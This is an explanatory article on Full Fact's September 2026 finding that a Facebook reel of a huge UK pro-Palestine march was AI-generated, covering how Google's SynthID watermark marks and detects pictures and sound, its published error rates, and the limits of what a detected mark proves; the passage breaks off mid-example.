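# The AI-generated video of a UK pro-Palestine march that Full Fact exposed in September 2026

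## The video and what Full Fact found

On 29 September 2026, Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims in public debate, published *Video of huge pro-Palestine rally in the UK is AI-generated* (2026) by the journalist Elise Hutchinson. She reported that a Facebook video of an apparently enormous march had been made by a generative model rather than filmed. Generative models are software that learns from many existing pictures, films or sounds and makes new ones, usually from a typed request.

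The video is a Facebook reel, a short clip, captioned "UK peoples Stand with Palestine 🇵🇸 free Palestine free Gaza". One shot shows the view from a tall building. Hutchinson described the claim as being that the video shows a huge number of people on a pro-Palestine march in the UK. Full Fact found that the video is AI-generated. Both the pictures and the sound carry SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which is a hidden signal that software can detect but people do not notice. Hutchinson also cited "other tell-tale signs" of a fake.

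The caption gives no city, date or number of marchers, and most of it is sentiment. Full Fact does not check opinions such as "free Gaza", but Hutchinson could check the video's implied claim that a crowd of this size recently gathered somewhere in the UK. The finding is that the clip is not a recording of a real march. It has no bearing on how many people in the UK support the Palestinian cause, and large pro-Palestine marches have taken place there.

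The watermark is the much more specific of the two grounds. It is a named technology, and Hutchinson found it in both the pictures and the sound. The verdict does not list the tell-tale signs. Full Fact's *Video of ‘British Muslims’ marching for ‘halal standards’ is an AI fake* gives examples of such signs from a different video, which showed a fake march through London. The protesters had distorted faces, and their placards had nonsense lettering. It would be a guess to assume that this video has the same flaws.

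### Generated, edited or miscaptioned

"Fake" is an imprecise word for a misleading video of a march, because there are quite different kinds, and the evidence that exposes one may not help expose another.

An **AI-generated video** is a clip whose pictures, and often sound, come from a generative model rather than a camera. Hutchinson's verdict was that the march reel is one, which means there was no crowd beneath the tall building and nobody filming from the window. The watermark in the audio means that AI generated or altered the sound too, so the clip doesn't just pair invented pictures with an untouched recording of a real demonstration.

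**AI-edited footage** is a genuine recording that someone has altered or enhanced with an AI tool. For example, a person could film a real march of two thousand people and use AI to fill the rest of the street, making the march look larger than it was. SynthID alone does not rule this out. When Full Fact found the same watermark in the pictures and sound of a supposed anti-government protest in Birmingham, it described SynthID as appearing in content that Google's tools had created or altered. The watermark therefore shows only that an AI tool was used on the file. Hutchinson needed more evidence to make the stronger claim that the video was "AI-generated", and presumably the tell-tale signs provided it.

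**Miscaptioned footage** is a genuine recording that someone presents as showing a different time, place or event. Full Fact's *Old video of crowd running through streets of Sheffield* (2026), published on the same day as the march check, dealt with a real video from August 2024 that people had reshared as though it showed an event in September 2026. Because such footage is real, a viewer who checks it for an AI watermark or distorted faces would find nothing wrong. The post can be exposed by finding an older copy of the same footage.

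The categories can also overlap. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) concerned a picture shared as showing a march in London on 16 May 2026, which the activist Tommy Robinson organised. Full Fact found that the image had been online since at least February. That date alone disproved the claim, but the image also carried a SynthID watermark. Some people had said the crowd was at a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach, but that concert took place on 2 May, also after the image appeared. In another case, Full Fact found AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport circulating together as supposed evidence of attacks on the airport in Riyadh.

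All these cases raise the question of **provenance**, which is where a piece of media came from and what was done to it. Good provenance for footage of a march would include who filmed it, where and when, and how it was edited. The published verdict on the September reel provides only a little of this. An AI tool that left a watermark was used to make the video, which was later posted on Facebook. The verdict does not include who used the tool, when they used it, or how the video reached Facebook.

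In a YouGov poll conducted for Full Fact (2026) at the end of March 2026, only 3% of UK adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Full Fact's June 2026 report recommends that the UK require large platforms, search engines and AI systems to label AI-generated content in a consistent way that works across services.

### What is not known about the clip

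Hutchinson does not identify who made the video or say whether the account that posted the reel generated it or found it elsewhere. A supporter who believed the clip was real could have written the caption, but so could someone who had just generated it. Showing that the poster lied would require evidence of what the poster knew, which a watermark does not provide.

The model that generated the video is also unknown. The verdict mentions "Google's SynthID watermark" because Google developed SynthID, but other companies' tools now add it too. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated*, on a clip posted a few days after the May march, described it as a watermark on content made with Google or OpenAI tools. A few weeks before the Palestine clip, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID watermark to trace a picture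 of the home secretary to OpenAI's tools.

Neither the claim nor Full Fact's verdict includes a figure for the video's reach, so the evidence supports calling it "a Facebook video" but not a viral one. Full Fact does publish such figures for some fakes, and reported that the Birmingham clip had more than 6,800 likes. Even likes are only a rough guide to how many people a video fooled, since liking a video and believing it don't always go together.

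### Who Full Fact is and how it works

Full Fact's *Who we are* says that anyone making serious claims in public, including fact-checkers, should get the facts right, give evidence and correct mistakes. The editor, Steve Nowottny, and ultimately the chief executive, Chris Morris, are responsible for individual editorial decisions. A board of volunteer trustees oversees the charity but stays out of editorial decisions. Hutchinson had joined Full Fact that month from foodfacts.org, a site she co-founded, where she had spent two years directing research into nutrition and health misinformation. She has a doctorate in cognitive linguistics.

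Full Fact's staff look for claims in newspapers, on websites and on social media. The charity has built AI tools to help them, particularly with repeats of claims it has already checked. The tools also cover broadcasts and podcasts, which would take people far too long to listen to. According to Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions*, the software supports the fact-checkers and does not replace them.

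Full Fact always has more material than its staff can write about, so it gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's lives, according to its *How we fact check*. These may be claims that many people have shared or that newspapers and broadcasters have featured prominently. Its core subjects follow the issues that regularly top a long-running Ipsos poll of public concerns, including immigration and health. For jokes and implausible posts, staff also look through the comments and responses for people who have been misled, and *Why we fact check what we fact check* reports that they find them more often than one might expect. The video of the supposed halal march, for example, had visible flaws, but it drew hundreds of comments from people who thought it was real.

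It is reasonable to infer that Full Fact checked the Palestine reel for a similar reason, but this inference can't replace the missing view count. Full Fact says false content made with AI now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything it checks. These fakes support a variety of causes, and Full Fact's list includes a march under Union Jacks and St George's flags, a British Army convoy on a street at night, and a police officer confronting people who were filming coaches of migrants.

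Full Fact articles state their conclusions in words, as Hutchinson's did, and the march check also shows a "FAKE" rating on an image. Separately, the charity belongs to a programme in which Meta, Facebook's owner, pays outside organisations to review posts on its platforms. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists the available ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. When Full Fact works under this programme, it can add a note to the article with the rating and the reason. In its note on the Unite the Kingdom picture, for instance, Full Fact explains that it rated the claim false because the image was online before the march took place. "Fake" is not one of Meta's terms, and a video's presence on Facebook does not show that the charity checked it under the programme. The verdict therefore does not show whether the September reel received a formal rating from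 Meta's list.

### The money from Meta and Google

Meta has paid Full Fact to check Facebook content since January 2019, and the amount Full Fact can claim depends on how much checking it does. Full Fact's *Funding* lists a payment of £342,712 from Meta under the programme in 2025, about 11% of the charity's total income of £3,054,478. Press Gazette's *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact* reported that Meta has ended the programme in the United States but kept it in other countries. Mark Frankel, who runs public affairs at Full Fact, told Press Gazette that direct access to Meta's users had been an "absolute godsend", because the people who most need a fact check are the hardest to reach.

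Google was the other large technology funder, and its support did end abruptly. Full Fact (2025) announced on 16 October 2025 that it had received more than £1 million the year before from Google, either directly or through funds Google supports, and that all of this money had now been cut or not renewed. Big technology companies had for some years provided over a third of the charity's income. Full Fact attributed the decision to American technology companies feeling that they needed to please the Trump administration, but it had just lost a major funder and is not a disinterested judge of Google's motives.

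Despite the loss, Full Fact's accounts for 2025 show about £360,000 from Google Ireland and a Google.org charitable fund, for AI tools and work on the data format of fact checks. Full Fact says its funders have no input into editorial content.

Full Fact, which had publicly criticised Google for withdrawing its funding, based its September 2026 verdict largely on Google's watermark. Anyone with access to a suitable detector can check the same reel for that watermark, so neither lingering loyalty to Google nor a grudge against it would be a strong reason to doubt the finding.

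## How SynthID marks and detects pictures and sound

SynthID started in August 2023 as an invisible watermark for still pictures. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since extended it to video, sound and text. The most detailed public account is *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), by the engineers who built the version for pictures. It describes an encoder that shifts the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small for people to notice, and a decoder that checks any picture for such shifts.

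The decoder needs only the picture itself, not the unmarked original or the prompt typed into the AI tool, so Full Fact could test a reel from Facebook without help from the person who made it. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive when a website strips out the metadata, where Content Credentials keep their signed record of how a file was made. The decoder checks for a signal that an encoder put there, whereas an AI classifier estimates from a file's general appearance whether AI made it.

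### Marking a finished picture

Some watermarking methods add the signal while the model generates the picture. These methods can avoid any loss of quality, but each depends on how a particular model works. Google has many models and keeps replacing them, and a fact-checker with a suspicious picture does not know which one might have made it. Gowal and colleagues therefore add the mark after generation, in a separate step that works on any model's output. Google can then use one system for all its models and offer it to other companies.

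The drawback is that the encoder alters a finished picture. It also adds computing time, which the team tried to keep to a single-digit percentage of generation time. The encoder can mark a still picture only once it is complete, but it can largely mark video and sound while they are being generated.

Google can improve the decoder at any time, and the improvement then applies to every old file that anyone uploads. But Google cannot recall pictures that already carry an old mark, so each new version of the encoder adds another kind of mark that its decoders have to keep detecting, possibly for decades.

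The team trained the encoder to produce a mark that depends on the picture, so that someone who extracts the mark from one picture should have trouble using it on another.

### The training objective

Both parts are neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. Gowal and colleagues write the goal of the training as an optimisation problem. Take a picture x. The encoder f turns it into a marked picture, f(x). The decoder g returns +1 if it detects a mark and −1 if it does not. The symbol τ stands for an ordinary change that happens to pictures in circulation, such as a crop or a round of compression. The loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer from the decoder, and d measures how different two pictures look to a person. Training searches for the f and g that

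> minimise the average of ℓ( g(τ(f(x))), +1 ) + ℓ( g(τ(x)), −1 )
>
> while keeping d( x, f(x) ) ≤ ε

The average runs over many pictures and many changes, and ε is the largest visible difference that the designers will accept.

The formula's first penalty applies when a marked picture has been changed in some way and the decoder misses the mark. The second applies when the decoder finds a mark in a picture that never had one. Without it, a decoder that labelled every picture as marked would score perfectly. The formula includes the changes τ because a mark that survived only in the untouched file would be useless on social media. The limit ε prevents the encoder from using an obvious mark, such as large letters across the picture.

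A system that does well on average can handle the crops, filters and compression that most pictures go through. But someone who wants to remove or forge a mark will search for the one change that works. Training against the worst possible change is much harder, and the team describes that problem as largely unsolved. They aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

The distance d is also hard to define, because no formula matches the human eye. Standard measures of picture similarity miss small but obvious blemishes, so the team used them mainly for rough comparisons between versions and relied on people to make the decision.

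### Robustness, quality and payload

A watermark can carry a message, called the payload. SynthID-O, the variant of the picture watermark that Google offers to partner companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. That is only about 17 characters of plain text, but it is plenty for a code number. When several companies use the same watermark, the payload can distinguish between them. This is presumably how a detector can trace a picture to a particular company, as with the fake picture of Shabana Mahmood that Full Fact linked to OpenAI.

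In a third version of the training problem, the decoder must recover every bit of the payload instead of giving a single yes or no. Gowal and colleagues train for detection and payload recovery separately, so a detector can report a mark without decoding the message.

Robustness, quality and payload compete. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see. A longer message has to share the same faint changes among more bits, which makes each bit easier to destroy. StegaStamp, an older method that the team tested for comparison, shows what happens when designers favour strength. Its marks survived every noisy or degraded picture in the test, even at the most severe settings, but human raters noticed more damage from StegaStamp than from any other method. (It also did badly with spatial changes such as rotation, so visibility did not buy it everything.)

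The team tested in two ways whether people could see the watermark. During development, colleagues compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, zooming in to try to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This was a hard test because the colleagues had learned what their own watermarks tended to look like. In a more realistic test, outside raters saw one version of a picture at a time and reported any flaws. For each watermarking method, the team collected 10,000 ratings on 1,000 AI-generated pictures, with half the ratings for marked versions. It excluded raters who missed too many of the obvious flaws planted in dummy pictures. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of all the methods.

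Pictures with very little detail are the hardest to mark, because changes to them are hard to hide. Logos, sparse drawings and slow colour gradients all cause trouble, and the designers can choose to leave a nearly uniform picture unmarked. Google's help page for its public check, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, also lists a lack of detail as one reason for an unclear result. A crowded street has a lot of detail, so there is no special reason to expect a weak mark in a video of a crowd.

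### How the decoder reaches a verdict

The decoder outputs a score, and Google has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. The true positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly flags. If Google lowers the threshold, both rates rise, because the detector catches more damaged marks but also raises more false alarms.

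Engineers usually fix the false positive rate first. They run the decoder on many pictures known to be unmarked and set the threshold at the score that only, say, one in a thousand of them exceeds. The true positive rate is then the share of marked pictures that score above that threshold. Either rate is nearly meaningless without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

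For a system that serves the public, Gowal and colleagues prefer a more careful rule with two tests. They collect one calibration set of unmarked pictures and another of marked pictures, and record how each picture scores. A new picture x then gets two p-values, which are measures of how unusual its score would be if a given hypothesis were true. For the hypothesis that x is unmarked, the p-value is

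> ρ₀(x) = (1 + number of unmarked calibration pictures that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of pictures in the set. A tiny ρ₀ means that unmarked pictures almost never score so high. The other p-value, ρ₁, concerns the hypothesis that x is marked. Its formula is the same, except that it counts the marked calibration pictures that score no higher than x, so a tiny ρ₁ means that marked pictures almost never score so low.

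Suppose each set has 9,999 pictures and the detector scores a still from a suspicious video. Four of the unmarked pictures score at least as high as the still, so ρ₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Of the marked pictures, 2,999 score no higher, so ρ₁ is 0.3. If the engineers reject a hypothesis whenever its p-value is 0.001 or less, they reject "unmarked" and keep "marked", so the detector reports a watermark.

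This rule limits both kinds of error. With a cut-off of α, it wrongly labels at most a share α of unmarked pictures as marked, and wrongly clears at most a share α of marked ones. The two-test system can guarantee both limits even when the scores of damaged marked pictures overlap with those of unmarked ones, which a single threshold cannot do. It can do this because the detector can return no verdict when a score is compatible with both hypotheses or with neither. A heavily damaged mark might well produce such a score.

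These limits hold on average, and only for files that resemble the calibration pictures. The team's remedy is to add altered copies of these pictures to the calibration sets and to update the sets when the files in circulation change. Adding the copies doubles the theoretical limit on each error rate from α to 2α, but the team never saw the error rates rise in practice.

### The published tests

Gowal and colleagues measured SynthID-O's robustness on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection commonly used to test image software. They chose realistic photographs because they consider them the most likely source of misinformation. They applied 30 kinds of change that anyone can make on a phone or that software makes automatically, including rotation, brightness changes, filters, compression and overlaid text.

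In one round, the researchers picked the strength of each change at random from a set range. In another, they used the most severe setting every time. They kept the same detection threshold throughout, because in real use the changes made to a file are unknown. They set it so that, on average, 0.1% of unmarked pictures were wrongly flagged as marked under the severe settings.

| Type of change | True positive rate, random strength | True positive rate, worst-case strength |
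|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reduced quality | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All changes together | 99.98% | 99.72% |

Across all changes at random strengths, the decoder missed about 2 marked pictures in 10,000. At worst-case strengths it missed 28 in 10,000. It did worst on combinations of changes at their most severe, where it missed about one picture in fifty. The closest rival overall was WAM, a method from researchers at Meta, which detected 90.62% of marks at random strengths, 83.37% at worst-case strengths and 55.96% in the worst-case combinations.

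The payload was more fragile than the mark itself. In those worst-case combinations, the decoder read only 89.46% of SynthID-O's payload bits correctly. A code number with about one wrong bit in ten is useless unless the designers have reserved part of the payload for correcting errors. A detector may therefore find a mark in a badly damaged picture but be unable to identify whose it is.

These are very good results, but they do not measure the accuracy of the video and audio detectors that flagged the march reel. SynthID's own developers ran the tests, which covered only still photographs and SynthID-O, the partner variant. They chose the 0.1% false positive rate for the comparison, and Google may well run its public detectors at a stricter setting. Facebook reels are compressed video, often copied from one account to another, and tests on single photographs cannot reproduce the effects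 of that compression and copying.

An everyday change to an image can also stop Google's detector from finding the mark. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tried the detector on a photograph of a screen displaying a Google AI image, and it did not find the mark (EBU, 2026). One failure does not give an error rate, but anyone with a phone can make the same change.

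### Video frames and sound

SynthID treats a video as a sequence of still pictures with a soundtrack. According to Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, an older guide to the technology, the software adds a mark to the pixels of every frame. DeepMind designed the mark to survive cropping, filters, colour changes, compression and changes of frame rate. Frame rate matters only for video, and converting a clip from 30 frames per second to 24 means dropping or blending some of the frames. Since every frame carries the mark, the detector still has many marked frames to check.

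Sound needs a different method because it has no pixels. A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that gives the air pressure from one instant to the next. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023), which announced a music generator called Lyria, gave the first public description of how SynthID handles sound. The software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which is in effect a picture of the sound, with time along one side and pitch along the other. Brightness shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment.

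According to DeepMind's guide, the software then adds the watermark to the spectrogram and converts the result back into a waveform, using properties of the audio to keep the mark inaudible. The mark is part of the sound itself, and DeepMind designed it to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. A detector can also scan different points in a track and identify which parts carry the mark, so it may find a generated passage inside an otherwise ordinary recording.

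The evidence for the video and audio marks is thinner than for still pictures. DeepMind lists the edits that these marks should withstand but does not give their true or false positive rates. Gowal and colleagues reasonably expect their conclusions about deployment and threats to carry over to audio, but that expectation concerns engineering lessons, not measured performance.

SynthID treats frames and sound separately, so either can test positive without the other, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If someone laid an AI-generated chant over a genuine recording of a march, for example, only the sound would carry a mark.

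### The Gemini check and the Detector

Google has built a detector into Gemini, its chatbot app. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced a check for pictures on 20 November 2025. A check for video followed in December, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The user uploads a clip and asks whether Google AI made it. According to Google's description at launch, Gemini scans the soundtrack and the pictures separately and reports where in the clip it finds a mark. For example, it might report that the sound carries SynthID between the tenth and twentieth seconds and that the pictures carry none.

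At launch, a clip could be up to 100 MB and 90 seconds long, and Google's help page still gives those limits. Google also allows each user about ten video checks in 24 hours, totalling up to five minutes of footage. A fact-checker could use up that allowance in a busy morning.

Users can misread Gemini's answers in two ways. When Gemini reports a watermark in a section of a video, this does not mean that every part of that section carries one. Gemini also adds its own reasoning to the result of the scan, so a user who asks whether a video is real may get SynthID's watermark reading and Gemini's opinion in the same paragraph.

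In May 2025 Google launched a separate website that scans a file and highlights the parts most likely to carry a mark (*SynthID Detector*). It was open only to early testers and, according to the EBU, journalists who work in fact-checking and verification. More than a year later, eight days after Full Fact published its check of the march reel, Kohli (2026) announced a public version in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

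Gemini detects only the marks of Google's own tools, while the Detector also reads marks from other companies. Hutchinson's positive result therefore points to a Google tool if she used Gemini, but another company's tool might have made the reel if she used the Detector.

The public Detector accepts three video formats, 11 picture formats and six sound formats. In video and audio, it flags the segments that carry a mark. Rijo reports that it returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and that the second means the software found no confident signal. According to Google's help page for Gemini, the result there can also be unclear, for instance because an edit was too small to leave a detectable mark. The Detector has no such category, and its wording suggests that doubtful files go under "not detected", together with files that never had a mark.

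Google acknowledges that in very rare cases the Detector flags unwatermarked content, but Rijo found no accuracy rates in its documentation. The rate matters because people now make about a million SynthID checks a day, according to Google. If every file were unmarked and the false positive rate were the 0.1% from the published tests, the tools would raise about 1,000 false alarms daily. Google presumably uses a stricter threshold, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

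Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, which Simons (2026) complained about in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Google's terms also forbid automated bulk checking. That ban is inconvenient for researchers who might want to scan thousands of reels, but it has a plausible security reason. Someone who can query a detector without limit can keep altering a marked picture until the detector stops flagging it. Gowal and colleagues list rate limits on queries as one possible defence.

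### How much content carries the mark

Google said it had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025 and more than 20 billion by that November. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) put the total on 19 May at more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026 Google's figure was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

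The totals are Google's own, and their units vary. Google usually counts pieces of content or images and videos, but Gowal and colleagues gave a figure of ten billion for images and video frames. A ten-second clip can contain 300 frames, so the choice of unit makes a large difference. The growth is surely real, but the exact multiple is less reliable.

Other companies also use SynthID. In its May 2026 announcement, Google named OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as adopters, and mentioned an existing arrangement with the chipmaker NVIDIA. On the same day, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that pictures from its tools would carry SynthID. In July, Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) added Apple to the list of partners. The current position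 is set out below, including the marks that the public Detector can read according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

| Company | What it marks with SynthID | Can the public Detector read its marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pictures, video, sound and text | Yes, for pictures, video and sound |
| OpenAI | Pictures since May 2026 and supported audio since July 2026 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Video from its Cosmos models | Yes |
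| Kakao | AI-generated content, with no media types specified | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | AI-generated content, with no media types specified | Not on the list |
| Apple | Not specified | "Soon" |

A company that has announced a partnership does not necessarily mark all of its output. ElevenLabs has been a named partner since May, but DeepMind does not list it among the companies whose marks the Detector can read. OpenAI marks only "supported" audio. In October it extended its provenance work to text in the European Union, but it has not announced SynthID marks for video.

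OpenAI's public checker looks for both SynthID and Content Credentials, but recognises only signals from OpenAI's tools. It accepts pictures, audio files and PDFs but not video, so some journalists upload screenshots from a clip instead, according to the EBU. The screenshots may give a hint about the pictures, but the soundtrack would need a separate check as an audio file.

Based on the table, a Google tool is the most likely source of the march reel. The clip has marks in its pictures and sound, and Google is the only company listed with an announced SynthID mark for both video and audio. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which simulate physical environments, would be an odd choice for a Facebook reel. Still, Kakao's marks may cover video too, and someone could have animated a marked picture from ChatGPT in a different program and added a marked soundtrack.

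## What a detected watermark proves

Anyone who reasons from "this clip carries SynthID" to "this march did not happen as shown" relies on four premises:

1. The detector read the clip correctly, so the mark is really there.
2. An AI tool put it there.
3. The mark is there because a model generated the whole clip, not because someone used AI on part of a genuine recording.
4. A generated clip is not a record of the event that people claim it shows.

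Each premise assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who is 99% sure of three premises and 90% sure of the other should be about 87% sure that all four hold. For the march reel, the weakest premise is that a model generated the whole clip, and most of this section's hard cases concern it. Doubting one of the premises is no reason to think that the march was real, because a video can be fake even if the watermark doesn't prove it.

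### How often a positive result is right

In tests on still pictures, Gowal and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 99.98% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second figure means that the detector flags one in 1,000 unmarked files. It doesn't mean that one in 1,000 positive results is wrong, because that share also depends on how many of the checked files carry a mark.

Suppose fact-checkers run 10,000 clips through a detector with these rates, and 20% of the clips are watermarked. The detector flags nearly all of the 2,000 marked clips and about 8 of the 8,000 unmarked ones, so about 99.6% of the clips it flags are watermarked.

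Now suppose that members of the public check a million clips, of which only 1 in 1,000 is marked. The detector flags practically all of the 1,000 marked clips, but it also flags about 999 of the 999,000 unmarked ones. A positive is now right only about 50% of the time, although the detector is exactly the same. In general, if p is the share of checked clips that are marked,

> chance that a flagged clip is marked = p × TPR / ( p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR )

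where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

The march reel is much closer to the 20% case. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) estimates that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That figure isn't exactly p in the formula, because it includes fakes from tools that leave no SynthID mark, and the remainder includes written and spoken claims that nobody would put through a detector. But Hutchinson was checking a video of an implausibly large crowd with other signs of being fake, and the share of such videos with a mark could easily be above 20%.

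Ubergizmo's *Is It Real Or AI?* (2026) covered the launch of the free public tool for anyone who comes across an image or video and wonders whether it is real. Casual users who scan whatever turns up in their feeds will check a lot of ordinary footage, so a larger share of their positives will be false alarms.

The error rates in these examples come from elsewhere because Google has not published any for the video and audio detectors that people actually use. If the true false positive rate were 1%, a positive result would be correct about 96% of the time in the 20% case but only 9% of the time in the 1-in-1,000 case. At 0.01%, the figures would be 99.96% and 91%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate therefore matters much less to a fact-checker with good reasons for suspicion than to someone who checks clips at random.

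### A second positive from the soundtrack

Hutchinson found the mark in the sound as well as the pictures, which could strengthen the evidence. If the audio detector has the same error rates, the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and a clip has marks in both tracks or in neither, then each positive multiplies the odds that the clip is marked by 99.98/0.1, or about 1,000. In the 1-in-1,000 case, the first positive makes the odds roughly even, and the second raises them to about 1,000 to 1.

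Independence matters because the second positive adds less if whatever causes a false alarm on the pictures also tends to cause one on the sound. If the two errors always occur together, the second positive adds nothing.

| Evidence | Chance that the clip is marked, if 20% are | Chance that the clip is marked, if 1 in 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on the pictures only | 99.6% | 50% |
| Positive on both, independent errors | 99.9996% | 99.9% |
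| Positive on both, where 10% of false alarms on the pictures come with one on the sound | 99.96% | 91% |
| Positive on both, where errors always occur together | 99.6% | 50% |

There is some reason to expect the two detectors' errors to be independent. One detector looks for tiny changes to pixels and the other for changes to sound, and there is no obvious reason why a crowd scene that happens to resemble a marked picture would have a soundtrack that resembles marked audio. But the same software handles both results before a user sees them, so a fault there can affect both. Errors on the frames of a video are less likely to be independent, because the frames look so similar that a detector that misreads one may well misread the rest.

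Maarten Schenk, co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found such a fault after noticing that Gemini had given contradictory answers about a video. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a test with a real photograph, a real video and an AI-generated counterpart of each. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one, in varying order, and asked about each in turn. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. A fact-checker who uploaded a known fake and then genuine footage of a march could therefore have received a false positive for the genuine footage. A report of marks in both tracks would have been no more reliable than a report of marks in one.

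Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this. Hutchinson's article came out more than two months later, so the fault should not have affected it. But a 0.1% error rate measured in a laboratory does not include mistakes of this kind.

The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) documented a stranger failure. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene, in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's reporters asked Gemini to check the White House version for SynthID and got three different answers:

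- Gemini first cited SynthID results and replied that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the picture.
- A few hours later it did not mention SynthID and called the picture an authentic photograph.
- Less than an hour after that, it cited SynthID again and replied that the picture was not made with Google AI.

Google's staff could not reproduce the first answer and never explained the discrepancy. The picture was certainly doctored, but whoever edited it may have used another company's tool, so the doctoring does not show which of the two SynthID readings was wrong. The second answer may not have involved the detector. Fact-checkers should save the exact question and answer, which The Intercept had not fully done, and repeat the check in a new chat.

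The most relevant evidence came three weeks after the march check, on 21 October, when Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The denials do not prove that the images were free of AI, since a politician may not know what a staff member or a phone's software did to a picture. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that it found something to fix. The five cases were images, not videos with marks in two tracks, but Hutchinson's result predates the update. Running the reel through the updated detector would be an easy and useful test.

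Berg (2026) complained to Google in February that its picture detector wrongly flagged genuine photographs that had been edited in Adobe Lightroom, a standard program for photographers. This is one person's unconfirmed account. If it is right, false alarms are concentrated among carefully edited professional pictures, and an average error rate would understate how often they occur in the pictures news organisations publish.

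Courts tend to ask for known error rates before they trust a forensic method. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, judged three watermarks for AI-written text, including a version of SynthID, against the criteria that US federal courts use for expert evidence, and found that they fell short. Video watermarks work quite differently, so the result does not apply directly to them, but the missing error rates would be a problem for a lawyer who wanted to use the march reel's watermark in court.

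A fact check does not need to meet that standard. There were already good reasons to suspect the reel, and both tracks tested positive, so a simple misreading is unlikely.

### Forged marks

Gowal and colleagues recognise forgery as one of the main threats to a watermarking system. In a forgery, someone makes a detector find a watermark on content that no AI tool produced. The researchers' defences make this harder but cannot rule it out.

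The designers defend each mark by tying it to its picture, and they also recommend some randomness so that nobody can predict the mark on a simple or familiar picture. During development, they had people attack the system and added the kinds of attack that succeeded to their automatic tests. They aimed for it to withstand stronger attacks than they expected in real use.

Besides limiting queries to its detectors, Google can protect SynthID by keeping its models private and choosing which customers receive an encoder. These restrictions get harder to maintain as more companies adopt the system. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that wider access leaves the system more exposed to attack, and that false positives matter more if Google releases parts of it openly.

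A detector can also check whether the payload is one that Google or a partner uses, and can decline to give a verdict if several possible payloads fit. The team also explored combining the watermark with a database of fingerprints, which are compact numerical summaries of the pictures that a company's models have generated. A picture would then be identified as AI-generated only if it had the right payload and matched a stored fingerprint, so a forged watermark alone would not be enough.

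Fingerprints cost money to store, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so a company might keep them only for a limited time. A picture that really was AI-generated several years ago might then fail the check. The team describes the combination as a way to reduce forgery, but does not claim that the public detectors use it.

It is hard to see who would have forged the watermarks in the march reel. Forgery would help someone who wanted to discredit genuine footage, but the account that posted the reel presented it as a real show of support. An opponent would have had to forge marks in both the pictures and the sound of a real recording, then get that copy into circulation under a sympathetic caption. That is possible, but a much simpler explanation is that a supporter or a page seeking clicks generated the crowd.

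### A generated clip or an edited recording

Even a real watermark added by an AI tool does not prove that AI made the whole clip. According to Google's help page, a SynthID result means that Google's models created or edited "all or part" of the content. When Full Fact found SynthID in both the pictures and sound of four fake videos of Muslims praying in British streets, it cautioned that a watermark does not show how AI was used.

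The size of the marked area may also be a poor guide to how much AI changed. The picture encoder works on a finished picture, so a tool that changed only one placard could leave a mark across the whole frame. Very small edits may leave no detectable mark, which is some reason to think a marked file had more than a trivial change. But Gowal and colleagues list the handling of partial watermarks as future work.

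For example, on 29 April, during the 2026 Scottish election campaign, John Swinney, the first minister and leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), posted a photograph of himself with supporters under a digital billboard. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026) found blurred faces, distorted writing on the signs and bodies that seemed to merge. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether the picture was real.

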